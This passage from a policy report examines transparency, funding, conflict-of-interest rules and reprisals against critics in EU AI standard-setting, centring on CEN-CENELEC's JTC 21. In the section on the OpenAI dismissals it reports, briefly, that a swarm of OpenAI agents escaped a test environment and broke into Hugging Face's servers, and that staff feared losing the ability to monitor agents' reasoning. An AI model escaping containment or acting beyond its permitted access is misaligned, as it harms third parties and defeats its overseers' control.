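It conceded much less on openness. It argued that drafts and minutes were not EU law, and that disclosing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it had to refuse access unless there was an overriding public interest. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, mainly because of those rules' provisions on conflicts of interest. It wrote that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model before they disclosed even their committee members. This is hard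 to follow, because the bodies sell standards, not membership lists.

The commercial argument covers entire classes of documents without any assessment of individual ones. Anjinho criticised similar reasoning on 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, when she confirmed that the Commission had committed maladministration by presuming that a risk report on the social network X was confidential without assessing it individually. The Commission held that report, but it said it didn't hold the documents that the JTC 21 campaigners had requested, so it had nothing to assess.

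Future requests should therefore name documents that the Commission is likely to have. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on the AI standards, including how they have enabled civil society to take part. Commission officials commented on all the drafts in their February 2025 review, and some probably took notes at meetings. The Commission can also demand any draft from the standards bodies, although it could still cite their commercial interests to refuse a request for a copy.

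Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said the Commission's detailed answers had not resolved the question of transparency. She pointed out that the 2024 ruling dealt with finished standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

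The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed finished standards and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency is important when designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

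The decision doesn't clear JTC 21 of company domination, because Anjinho judged only the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN, CENELEC or their members. Her suggestions are not binding. EU institutions follow 78 per cent of the Ombudsman's suggestions, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026), but that average covers all subjects. To follow these suggestions, the Commission would also have to persuade CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

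The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies. It could write disclosure duties into its next standardisation request, as it did with the six-monthly reports, or attach them to the grants it pays these bodies. They can decline a request, but few companies would need their AI standards if the Commission never cited those standards. Parliament and the Council could also put the duties into the new Standardisation Regulation, which would be more durable. ANEC and BEUC have proposed letting the Commission name additional civil society organisations in each request and giving those organisations direct and free access to the work. This would let more critics take part, but the public would still depend on what they were free to disclose.

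The case took 16 months from complaint to decision. In that time EN 18286 went from a working draft to a cited standard. Even a decision entirely in the campaigners' favour would have come too late for anyone to use the minutes to change the standard.

### What more open bodies publish

The European Commission's expert groups show how much a body with industry members can publish. Under the 2016 rules, officials must put agendas, minutes and participants' submissions in a public register, unless disclosure would harm an interest protected by the regulation on access to documents. One of these groups is the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises the Commission on priorities for standards. The Commission established it through *Setting up the group of experts 'High-Level Forum on European Standardisation'* (2022) and has since extended it for three years, according to ETUC's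 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The High-Level Forum on European Standardisation's *Recommendations on national inclusiveness* (2024) is free to download and lists its 19 participants: eight countries, six business associations, three civil society organisations and two entries for standards bodies. By contrast, the campaigners had to search LinkedIn to identify part of JTC 21's membership. Associations of large technology companies took part although the list is public, and CEN-CENELEC co-led the work. The list doesn't show who wrote which recommendation, so it would help readers detect an imbalance among participants but not a dominant drafter.

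The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, goes much further. Anyone can join its mailing lists for free, and it publishes the messages, successive drafts and minutes online. Groups must confirm meeting decisions on their mailing lists, so people who couldn't afford to travel can still object. In 2025 the IETF set up a group on how website owners can tell AI developers whether they may use a site's content. A writers' association, for example, can read that group's entire debate without taking part.

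The IETF can afford to open its drafts because it gives its finished standards away and relies on meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society. CEN and CENELEC's members would have to replace some income from selling standards before they could do the same. Open drafts also don't guarantee that participants disclose their interests. People take part in the IETF as individuals, and a consultant doesn't have to name a client.

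Openness also has drawbacks for participants. A poorly phrased message can remain searchable for decades, and an employer can read what its engineer conceded. Some people will therefore negotiate by private email and post only the agreed result to the list, so the record will look more open than the discussion was. The amount of material favours organisations with staff to read it. If a disputed clause produces 30 messages a day and each takes two minutes to read, following it takes an hour a day. A volunteer for a patients' group would get more from two pages of good minutes than from the full archive.

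### A minimum disclosure list

A standards committee could meet most of the campaigners' demands without copying the IETF. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group has already asked experts which interests they represent, so the committee could publish the totals and the response rate immediately. A full declaration of employers and clients would take a little longer, about 33 hours in total if 200 experts each spent ten minutes on the form.

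The committee could let people read drafts online but not download them, and withhold only the last version before publication, because that version competes most directly with the standard on sale. Minutes could attribute objections to an interest, such as consumers or software producers, rather than to a person. A company that wants a passage kept confidential should have to mark it and give a reason, and the committee's secretariat should decide.

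These measures would meet the campaigners' requests for affiliations, clients, minutes and working documents, with limited exceptions. They would not balance the committee's membership, but they would let the campaigners and the Commission base their arguments on the same figures. The periods in the table are suggestions for a committee that meets about once a month.

| Record | When to publish it | What the committee may leave out |
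|---|---|---|
| Each expert's employer, appointing body and, for consultants, clients who pay for the work | Before the expert's first meeting, with updates every three months | Names of individuals who hold no office and do not edit the text |
| Agendas | Two weeks before the meeting | Details of security weaknesses |
| Minutes with decisions, objections and how the convenor resolved them | Three weeks after the meeting | Who said what, unless the speaker agrees |
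| Each draft sent to the group for comment | The day the group receives it | The last version before publication, and passages that would help an attacker |
| Comment log with the commenter's organisation, the decision and the reason | With the next draft | Trade secrets, replaced by a one-line description |
| A list of everything withheld, with reasons | With each release | Nothing |

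## Paying for participation and handling conflicts of interest

Open records only help people who have time to read them. Time is also the largest expense of sitting on a standards committee, and somebody has to fund it. A critic may hesitate to speak against the employer, donor or government that pays for their time.

### What a year of work costs

ETUC estimates that work on a single standard takes up to ten hours a month, or up to 120 hours a year. Following a whole working group takes far more time. ANEC estimates that JTC 21's five working groups require three full-time experts, which is 60 per cent of a full-time post for each group, or about 1,020 hours in a 1,700-hour working year. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some national standards organisations also charge a fee.

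The table gives a rough cost for three ways of taking part. The hours in the first two columns come from those estimates. The rest are assumptions: time costs €50 an hour, each person spends €3,000 a year on fees and travel, and the company sends four people who each give two days a week. Four is the number of current Microsoft employees the campaigners found in JTC 21.

| | Volunteer on one standard | Paid expert on one working group | Company team of four |
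|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 120 | 1,020 | 2,720 |
| Value of the time | €6,000 | €51,000 | €136,000 |
| Fees and travel | €3,000 | €3,000 | €12,000 |
| Total | €9,000 | €54,000 | €148,000 |

The company has almost 23 times as many hours as the volunteer, and it can expect to benefit from using them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the campaigners that the closer a standard is to a company's internal policy, the easier it is for the company to comply. If a consumer association's clause stops lenders from wrongly refusing loans, the applicants benefit rather than the association.

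Meetings alone can use up a volunteer's time. A group that meets for two hours twice a week takes about 17 hours a month, so a volunteer with ten hours to spare misses at least four meetings in ten, even without reading any drafts. Galvagna's civil society interviewees thought they had to attend nearly every meeting to keep their credibility. JTC 21's strict time limits for settling comments make this harder, because the group can't wait for a volunteer to catch up. In Galvagna's small survey of outside organisations, most representatives were certain that their group couldn't spare the time, and none were certain that it could.

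The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* cites the standards bodies' estimate that industry experts spend more than €900 million a year on standards work across the whole system, and puts the EU's contribution at about €18 million. BusinessEurope (2024), the employers' federation, says that industry funds up to 95 per cent of European standardisation and that EU money makes up only 0.53 per cent of contributions. The two sources must be using different measures, since €18 million is 0.53 per cent of about €3.4 billion, but in both, companies pay for most of the work. BusinessEurope presents this as good value for the taxpayer, but it also means that those with the most to gain from the text supply most of the labour.

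### Public grants

The EU funds the four Annex III organisations for all their standards work, not just AI. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, all as operating grants, which pay an organisation's general running costs. SBS receives an average of €1.65 million a year in action grants, which pay for specified activities. The total is about €4.2 million a year, less than 0.5% of what industry experts spend.

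At the rates in the table, three experts covering all five JTC 21 groups would cost about €264,000 a year, which is a fifth of ANEC's average grant but almost three-quarters of ETUC's. ETUC also has to follow standards on machinery, protective equipment and many other subjects that affect workers.

The Commission reports that EU funding for the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023 and that it mostly offsets their costs. ANEC (2025) replies that its own EU financing is still about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, although the work has expanded. Both claims can be true, because they start from different years and ANEC's covers only its own funding.

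ANEC has tried to depend less on the EU. It has raised €1.4 million from other sources since 2017, roughly €175,000 a year, but that is about 11 per cent of its combined income from these sources and the average EU grant. The EU grants bring more administrative work each year, which ANEC says in a paper it has to accept because there is "no option to EU financing". In the same paper, ANEC still calls on the Commission to replace its system of outside assessors and take final legal responsibility for standards. Dependence has evidently not silenced ANEC, although readers can't know what it decided to leave out.

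The way the EU awards the money gives the four organisations some protection. *The EU continues to support EU standards* (2025), published by EISMEA, the agency that manages the grants, announced a call worth €5.773 million that only these four could enter. This makes it hard for an official who dislikes ANEC's criticism to give its money to a friendlier consumer group in the next round, but it also keeps out groups that work on privacy or discrimination. ANEC wants the revised Standardisation Regulation to name the four as beneficiaries, which would make their funding safer but make it harder to include the groups now left out.

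Others want the state to pay for more participation or to develop the standards itself. At a hearing in March 2026 held by the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, the small-business association SMEunited asked for dedicated money in the EU budget for organisations like SBS. ETUC complained that fees keep out non-commercial groups. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that the European Disability Forum argued for an accountable body to develop the standards that support EU law, citing the US Access Board as a model. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told Galvagna in 2023 that governments should either pay for much more public-interest participation or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

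### Foundations, companies and the body itself

Foundation money comes from outside the institutions a group is trying to influence. The European AI & Society Fund, a pool supported by several foundations, paid for ANEC's task force of nine consumer experts. But foundation funding usually follows the foundation's timetable. The Mercator Foundation financed an earlier ANEC and BEUC project on AI standards, which ran from 2022 to 2024 and ended almost two years before the Commission cited the first AI Act standard. If a foundation changes its priorities, a group may be unable to keep paying an expert it has trained.

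Company donations raise a more direct problem when the recipient comments on the donor's products. Google.org paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues, and two Microsoft employees sat on the report's advisory group. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, one of them had edited ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission rejected for the AI Act's quality management rules. Faveri and colleagues list that standard among the core standards whose recognition across jurisdictions would be a first measure of progress. This doesn't prove that the donor or the advisers influenced the report, since many people with no such ties also recommend the standard. Readers can see these ties only because the report names its funder and its advisers' employers.

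Gifts from founders and investors are harder to judge because they often come through a foundation. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was supporting fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said the money drew lawmakers' attention to future catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the rules it encouraged would benefit the leading companies. Supporters of such grants say that strict safety rules would cost Anthropic money too, and that few other donors were willing to pay for the work.

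When a group receives money can matter as much as who gives it. In 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profits while California's attorney general was still reviewing its plan to restructure. A coalition of Californian charities was pressing him to protect the assets of OpenAI's own non-profit. The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend them even on work that OpenAI might not welcome, but they may still have hoped for another grant. A group that expects to comment on an official decision affecting a donor could refuse the donor's money until the decision has been made.

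The body itself can also fund participation. Companies already help to finance some bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, and in November 2024 Amazon sponsored JTC 21's plenary in Turin, drawing criticism on LinkedIn from academics and civil society. A levy on companies would be less conspicuous than sponsorship and more useful. If the 78 business representatives in the campaigners' sample each paid €700 a year, they would raise €54,600, enough to pay one expert to follow one working group. Companies could object that they already pay national fees and most of the system's costs, and small firms would need an exemption. The committee should have no say in who receives the money, because companies could otherwise choose their own critics.

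### Cuts and political pressure

European think tanks lost a large share of their EU operating money in the Commission's 2025 funding round. The French outlet L'Informé put the shortfall at €7.8 million, according to the Croatian report *U Bruxellesu cvatu euroskeptični i desno orijentirani think tankovi, podržava ih Amerika* from N1. Many had used the grants for basic costs such as salaries. Conservative groups, including the Hungarian-backed MCC Brussels, had complained that the EU was paying for propaganda in favour of deeper integration. Fabian Zuleeg, whose European Policy Centre lost its grant, said it had become politically harder to justify supporting pro-European organisations. A Commission spokesman didn't directly answer whether the decision was political, but said the process was very competitive and followed clear criteria. Of 203 applicants, 70 received money.

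Members of the European Parliament have fought over the same question. In November 2026, two members, from the centre-right EPP and the conservative ECR groups, proposed limits on operating grants and on advocacy paid for with EU money. Their working document, which is not Parliament's position, followed nearly two years of allegations that the Commission had secretly paid environmental groups to lobby on its behalf. The European Environmental Bureau, a party to the dispute, says in *Two years of allegations, still no evidence* (2026) that the two members failed to substantiate that claim. In April, a majority of members had rejected amendments against such funding, according to the Bureau's *European Parliament Defends Democracy Again* (2026).

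Critics of these grants reasonably object that a government can make public support look stronger than it is by paying groups to campaign for its proposals. This is a good reason to publish grant agreements and to forbid officials from dictating a group's lobbying. A ban on advocacy would do more damage, because commenting on a draft standard is advocacy, and ANEC's operating grant exists to pay for such comments.

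The next EU budget may shrink the money available to groups outside the Annex III system, such as human rights organisations. In October 2026 the Irish presidency of the Council proposed cutting AgoraEU, the planned programme for democracy, civil society, media and culture, by 30 per cent, from €8.582 billion to €6.007 billion. It proposed cutting the budget as a whole by about 8 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget 2028–2034* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the AgoraEU cut. Groups outside the Annex III system would bear most of the AgoraEU cut because the Annex III grants come from a different programme.

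Germany has cut funding more quickly. On 12 November 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved cutting about €20 million from "Live Democracy!", a federal programme against extremism, and the government sent rejections to dozens of projects the next day. The family minister, Karin Prien, said that new criteria would help projects reach a "silent majority" at risk of turning away from democracy, and that promoting diversity was not a sufficient aim on its own. Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2026) says the cuts undermine work against racism and antisemitism. CLAIM, one of the affected groups, had used the money to help record anti-Muslim discrimination. Without such records, experts who want a standard to require bias tests have less evidence of whom bias harms.

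In the United States, a February 2025 presidential memorandum told agencies to align their funding for non-governmental organisations with the national interest and the administration's priorities. Its supporters can fairly say that no private group has a right to federal money. Faveri and colleagues report that the administration has also challenged some large foundations and the organisations they support, and that many corporate funders reduced or ended ties in 2025. A group that lost a federal grant therefore had fewer other funders to approach.

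### Funding safeguards and the evidence for them

The usual advice is to have several donors and cap the share any one provides. A strict cap would close some of the groups it is meant to protect. If no donor could supply more than a quarter of ANEC's budget, ANEC would need a total budget of almost €5.5 million to accept an EU grant of €1.37 million. It would have to raise €4.1 million a year elsewhere, more than twenty times what it raises now. A cap makes more sense for company donations, which a group can refuse more easily than its core public grant.

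Diversified funding also protects civil society groups less than many donors have assumed. The networks behind an EU-backed project on civil society surveyed their members and received 195 replies from more than 68 countries. Sih, Abruzzini and Wieczorek (2026) report in *Diversifying funding was supposed to protect civil society* that mid-sized local organisations were hit hardest, although they had the most diversified funding. Nine in ten of them reported cuts, and 59 per cent had become less vocal in public. The survey doesn't prove that diversification failed, since these groups might have done even worse with one donor, and the networks have an interest in showing the damage. But the results fit the explanation that having several donors protects a group when one takes offence, and much less when governments and foundations all cut back at once.

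Multi-year grants suit work on AI standards better than annual grants, because a standard can take five years and an annual grant may run out partway through. A multi-year grant protects a group only if the donor commits the money. In October 2024 several health organisations signed framework partnership agreements with the European Commission. These agreements set terms for future funding but did not guarantee any, and the Commission then offered no operating grants for 2025. It had known about the budget cuts since December 2023 but had not warned the organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman slams EU executive’s silence over EU4Health grant freeze*. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had no legal duty to offer the grants but should have told the organisations in time. A group offered a framework agreement should therefore budget and hire only with money the donor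 has already committed.

A pooled fund puts an independent board between the donors and the recipients, so a company or foundation can't withdraw its money from one group after a critical report. The donors can still stop paying into the pool, and their choice of subject still limits what the fund supports. ANEC's task force shows that a pool can bring new experts into the national committees. It provides little evidence on whether those experts speak more freely than they would with money from a single foundation. That comparison would require records of what they said in closed meetings.

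Publishing a group's accounts is the cheapest safeguard against pressure from donors, though it doesn't remove that pressure. The accounts should list each grant's donor, amount, purpose and end date, so that readers can see whether a grant was due for renewal when the group took a position.

A financial reserve may help more than any of these measures. An organisation with six months' running costs saved can lose a donor without dismissing its standards expert in the middle of a public enquiry. Few small groups have such savings, partly because many grants pay only for project costs. A funder that wants independent critics could allow, say, a tenth of each grant to go into a reserve.

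### Two panels with rules and a committee without them

Funding can create conflicts of interest, and companies' experts have them too. The EU's Scientific Panel on AI has the strictest rules on these conflicts. Its members had to be independent of AI providers, and they serve renewable 24-month terms. They sign declarations of commitment and confidentiality, and the European Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest. Most work at universities, while others come from the public sector, independent research or civil society.

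Members with no financial ties to AI providers may still have a conflict of interest to declare. Some members have worked for organisations that need developers' permission to test unreleased models, which may give them a strong reason to stay on good terms with those developers. Published declarations help only if they cover access to models as well as financial ties.

The UN's Scientific Panel relies more on disclosure. The General Assembly's resolution requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It doesn't include the ban on everyone with a connection to industry that some civil society groups had wanted.

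JTC 21 has no comparable rule, although its standards, unlike the panels' advice, can acquire legal force. In meetings, experts hear a participant's name and country, but consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. Ernst & Young had assessed draft standards for the Commission in other fields while working for companies with an interest in AI. When the campaigners asked about this, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

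The European Commission opposes applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest and to report any that arises. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that this would exclude everyone who works for a provider of AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". The objection would be decisive if the rule applied in that form, because a committee without anyone who has built hiring software would probably write tests that nobody could carry out.

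But the Commission's 2016 rules require the declaration only from expert-group members appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently. Companies and associations can sit in the same groups and openly represent an interest, as six business associations do on the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation. JTC 21's working-group experts fall between these two categories. Aissani and Ruiz, in *Complementary responses to the Public Consultation*, written for ECOS, point out that these experts take part in their own capacity and represent their own interests, even though a national body appointed them. Treating them as independent individuals would exclude the company engineers among them, who could stay as representatives if they said whom they represent.

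### Declaring interests without excluding anyone

Aissani and Ruiz propose a middle course in which experts would disclose their affiliation, whom they represent and their own interests, but nobody would lose a seat. For consultants, this would mean naming their clients.

Suppose a consultant is working on a clause about wrongful refusals in credit scoring. A bank pays her to attend, a company that sells credit-scoring software pays her for unrelated audits, and a hospital is also a client. The rule should require her to name the bank, because it pays for her standards work, and the software company, because the clause would affect its costs, but not the hospital. If her contract forbids her to name the software company, she could describe it as "a seller of credit-scoring software" and let someone else edit the clause, though she could still speak on it.

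Engineers who work for AI companies could still take part under the rule, but other members would not mistake them for neutral. The rule would therefore meet the Commission's objection about expertise. Some consultants might leave because their clients insist on secrecy, and the committee would lose their skills. That loss seems acceptable, because the other members most need to know about clients that want to hide that they are paying for advice on a legal text.

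A more serious doubt is whether disclosure changes anything. In 2005 the psychologist Daylian Cain and two colleagues published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they advised even higher estimates, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Committee members are better placed than the estimators because they can question an expert and hear from rivals with opposite interests. But a declaration that nobody reads could still make experts feel free to push their interests harder.

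Declarations of interest therefore need to affect how the group works. The convenor could read out the relevant interests before the group discusses a clause, and experts with a declared stake in that clause could be barred from being its only editor. The declarations would also let the convenor identify experts who share an employer or client and count them as one voice.

The duty to declare interests has to apply to critics as well. ANEC's experts would declare the EU grant and the foundation money, and a professor would declare a laboratory paid for by Google. Some rights groups have good reason to protect individual donors from harassment, so the rule might cover only donors who give more than 5 per cent of a group's income, plus any gift from a company that the standard would regulate. An expert who makes a false declaration should lose any editing roles until they correct it. If the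 convenor could expel people over an incomplete form, a rule meant to expose company influence could easily be used to remove a volunteer who had forgotten to list a grant.

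## Protecting critics from reprisal

Expelling a volunteer over an incomplete form is a crude way to punish a critic. A convenor can also let a critic's term lapse, a developer can withdraw their access to a model, and an employer can dismiss them. A company can demand documents through its lawyers, and a government can refuse entry at the border. Each kind of reprisal calls for a different guarantee, and the AI bodies can provide few of these themselves.

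Three recent cases have had the most attention: OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, its legal demands on non-profit critics in 2025, and US visa bans on European campaigners in December 2025. These sanctions came from an employer, a party to a lawsuit and a government, not from a multistakeholder body. The cases therefore show the pressure that critics face, but they are not evidence that the bodies' own rules failed.

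| What a critic can lose | Guarantee that addresses it | Whether an AI body has it |
|---|---|---|
| The seat | Fixed term, with removal only for stated cause | Partly: the Advisory Forum and both scientific panels have fixed terms |
| Freedom to disagree publicly | Right to publish dissent | Partly: the Commission's general rules let outvoted members attach their reasons |
| Access to models or data | Written non-retaliation terms | None known; evaluators negotiate with each developer |
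| A job | Whistleblower law | No, this depends on legislation |
| Time and money spent on legal demands | Laws against abusive lawsuits | No, this depends on legislation |
| Entry to a country | A treaty duty on the host, or full remote participation | Partly: UN meetings in New York |

### Removal and dissent in the official bodies

The European Commission's description of the AI Act Advisory Forum lists no grounds for removing a member and no right to dissent. The general rules for expert groups apply unless the Forum's own rules of procedure depart from them. Those general rules include a vague test for removing a member and a right to annex a dissent.

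An official who wants to remove a critic can also wait for the critic's term to end. The Forum's first two-year terms end in mid-2028, so an organisation that publishes a hostile report that spring will do so just as the Commission decides on renewals. A single four-year term, the longest that Article 67 allows, would avoid this pressure without raising the maximum length of service. Inactive members would stay longer, but an attendance rule could deal with them.

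Members of the UN's Scientific Panel serve three-year terms, and the General Assembly's resolution appears to contain no rule on removing a member or publishing a minority view. The lack of a removal rule is less worrying than it would be in Brussels, because the Assembly appoints the members and removing one would presumably need a vote in front of 193 governments. Members also serve in a personal capacity, so a dissenter can publish an article under her own name. But governments will read the Panel's annual report, and few will look for the article. The Panel could solve this itself by printing signed dissents in the report.

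### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate and made OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak the main technical contact. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff, looking for the source of the leak, asked Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and a week later the company fired all three, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

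OpenAI says that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Its research leaders add that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but do not say how (full statement reprinted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

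The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email as the reason for firing her. Wang says the company had granted the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so her dismissal is the hardest of the three to understand.

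OpenAI did have something to protect, since the design of an unreleased model is very valuable to competitors. Somebody had apparently talked to a reporter, and an employer can't check messages that delete themselves. Korbak and Balesni say managers cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app but that this was not the only reason. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker, which he also denies. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the researchers say they never received written reasons, so outsiders can't settle who is right.

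The effect on other staff is easier to assess, though still uncertain. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but fear would be a natural reaction to seeing METR's main contact walked out of the building. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That hadn't happened by late October, when the company announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood staff inside its safety systems. Much of the pilot may predate the firings, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's attitude since then.

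Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how their staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would list the forbidden subjects and permitted channels, and name someone to decide doubtful cases the same day. Anthropic's October agreement with METR partly does this. Under it, METR's staff get access much like an employee's, and Anthropic's staff are supposed to share information except in listed categories, such as model architectures. An engineer can read that list before a conversation. The agreement would protect METR as well only if it limited Anthropic's right to end the access after a critical report.

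Standards committees have a similar problem with company engineers. Suppose a company tells a working group that testing for wrongful refusals is too expensive, and its own engineer then admits that the test takes two days. JTC 21's code of conduct forbids other members from naming him, but three of his colleagues may be in the room and hear him. The committee could ask every employer that sends an expert to sign a short promise not to punish experts for technical statements they make in meetings. A company could still punish the engineer on another pretext, but it would have to explain itself if he produced the signed promise.

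### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its protection depends on what the employee reports and to whom:

1. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
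2. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

Korbak's case shows how narrow this protection is. He says he had spent months raising concerns internally that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Those warnings went to people on the list, so they might be protected if a court accepted that the danger was specific enough. His conversations with METR would not be protected, because outside evaluators aren't on the list, even if the company invited them.

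Warnings about discrimination rarely meet SB 53's threshold either, so employees who give them have to rely on older employment law. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued in California state court, claiming the company fired him for repeatedly raising safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The filing gives only his side, but it shows that a dismissed employee can at least get a judge to examine the company's reasons, which an expert whom a committee stops inviting usually can't. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of suspected violations of any law, and New York's covers some independent contractors as well as employees.

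The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects far more people. It covers the self-employed, contractors' staff, job applicants, trainees and volunteers who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, and it makes an employer prove that a later dismissal had other grounds. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to infringements of the Act, and the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The directive normally protects disclosures to the press only if the authorities have failed to act, the public is in imminent danger, or a report to the authorities would be useless or dangerous.

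Although the directive is broad, it covers reports of lawbreaking, not objections to weak rules. If a consumer expert in JTC 21 learns from another member that a lender's software breaks the AI Act, she can report it to a regulator and the directive protects her. If she leaks a draft because its clause on lending is too weak, the directive almost certainly doesn't protect her, since a weak draft breaks no law. Most of what critics do in a standards committee is object to weak rules.

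### Legal demands on non-profits

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena (a legally enforceable demand for evidence) from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was the lawyer for Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company and worked on SB 53, California's AI safety bill, which was still before the legislature. OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand covering contacts with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. By October at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to an NBC News count cited by Futurism.

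OpenAI was in court against Elon Musk at the time and suspected that competitors were behind its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said the subpoenas were ordinary evidence-gathering and not a lawsuit against the groups. Calvin calls the lawsuit a pretext for intimidation, and both he and Johnston deny that Musk funds them.

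Kwon's question about money was fair, because critics who expect consultants to name their clients should expect to be asked who funds them. But OpenAI could have asked only that question, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered it. Correspondence about a state bill has little bearing on whether Musk was a donor. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

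Encode replied that it had no Musk funding and would hand over nothing. By October it had heard no more. Under federal rules, a recipient can object in writing, which leaves the other side to ask a judge for an order. But a group has to know this, and Encode had a lawyer on its staff. Forty hours of legal advice at €300 an hour would cost a volunteer organisation €12,000, more than the cost of a volunteer working on one standard for a year. The harm can also outlast the case. Futurism reports that insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project.

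Laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs) are the usual remedy for abusive litigation. California's lets a defendant ask a court to strike out a weak claim that arises from protected speech. It was of little use to Encode, because OpenAI had made no claim against Encode for a court to strike out. Under the EU's 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 7 May 2026, courts can dismiss unfounded claims early, order the claimant to pay the costs, and impose penalties in civil cases with a cross-border element. The directive would also let a Dutch consumer association seek compensation in a Dutch court if an American developer brought an abusive case against it in Texas. Like California's law, though, it probably would not cover a demand for documents in somebody else's lawsuit.

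A legal defence fund would fill this gap better than another statute. When a member receives a demand letter about their work in the body, the convenor could pay a lawyer a fixed sum per case to answer the first letter.

### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country: the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index. The department accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. It relied on a provision of immigration law covering people whose entry could have serious foreign policy consequences, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals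 for alleged online censorship*. The Global Disinformation Index called the bans "an authoritarian attack on free speech", Sahara Reporters (2025) reports.

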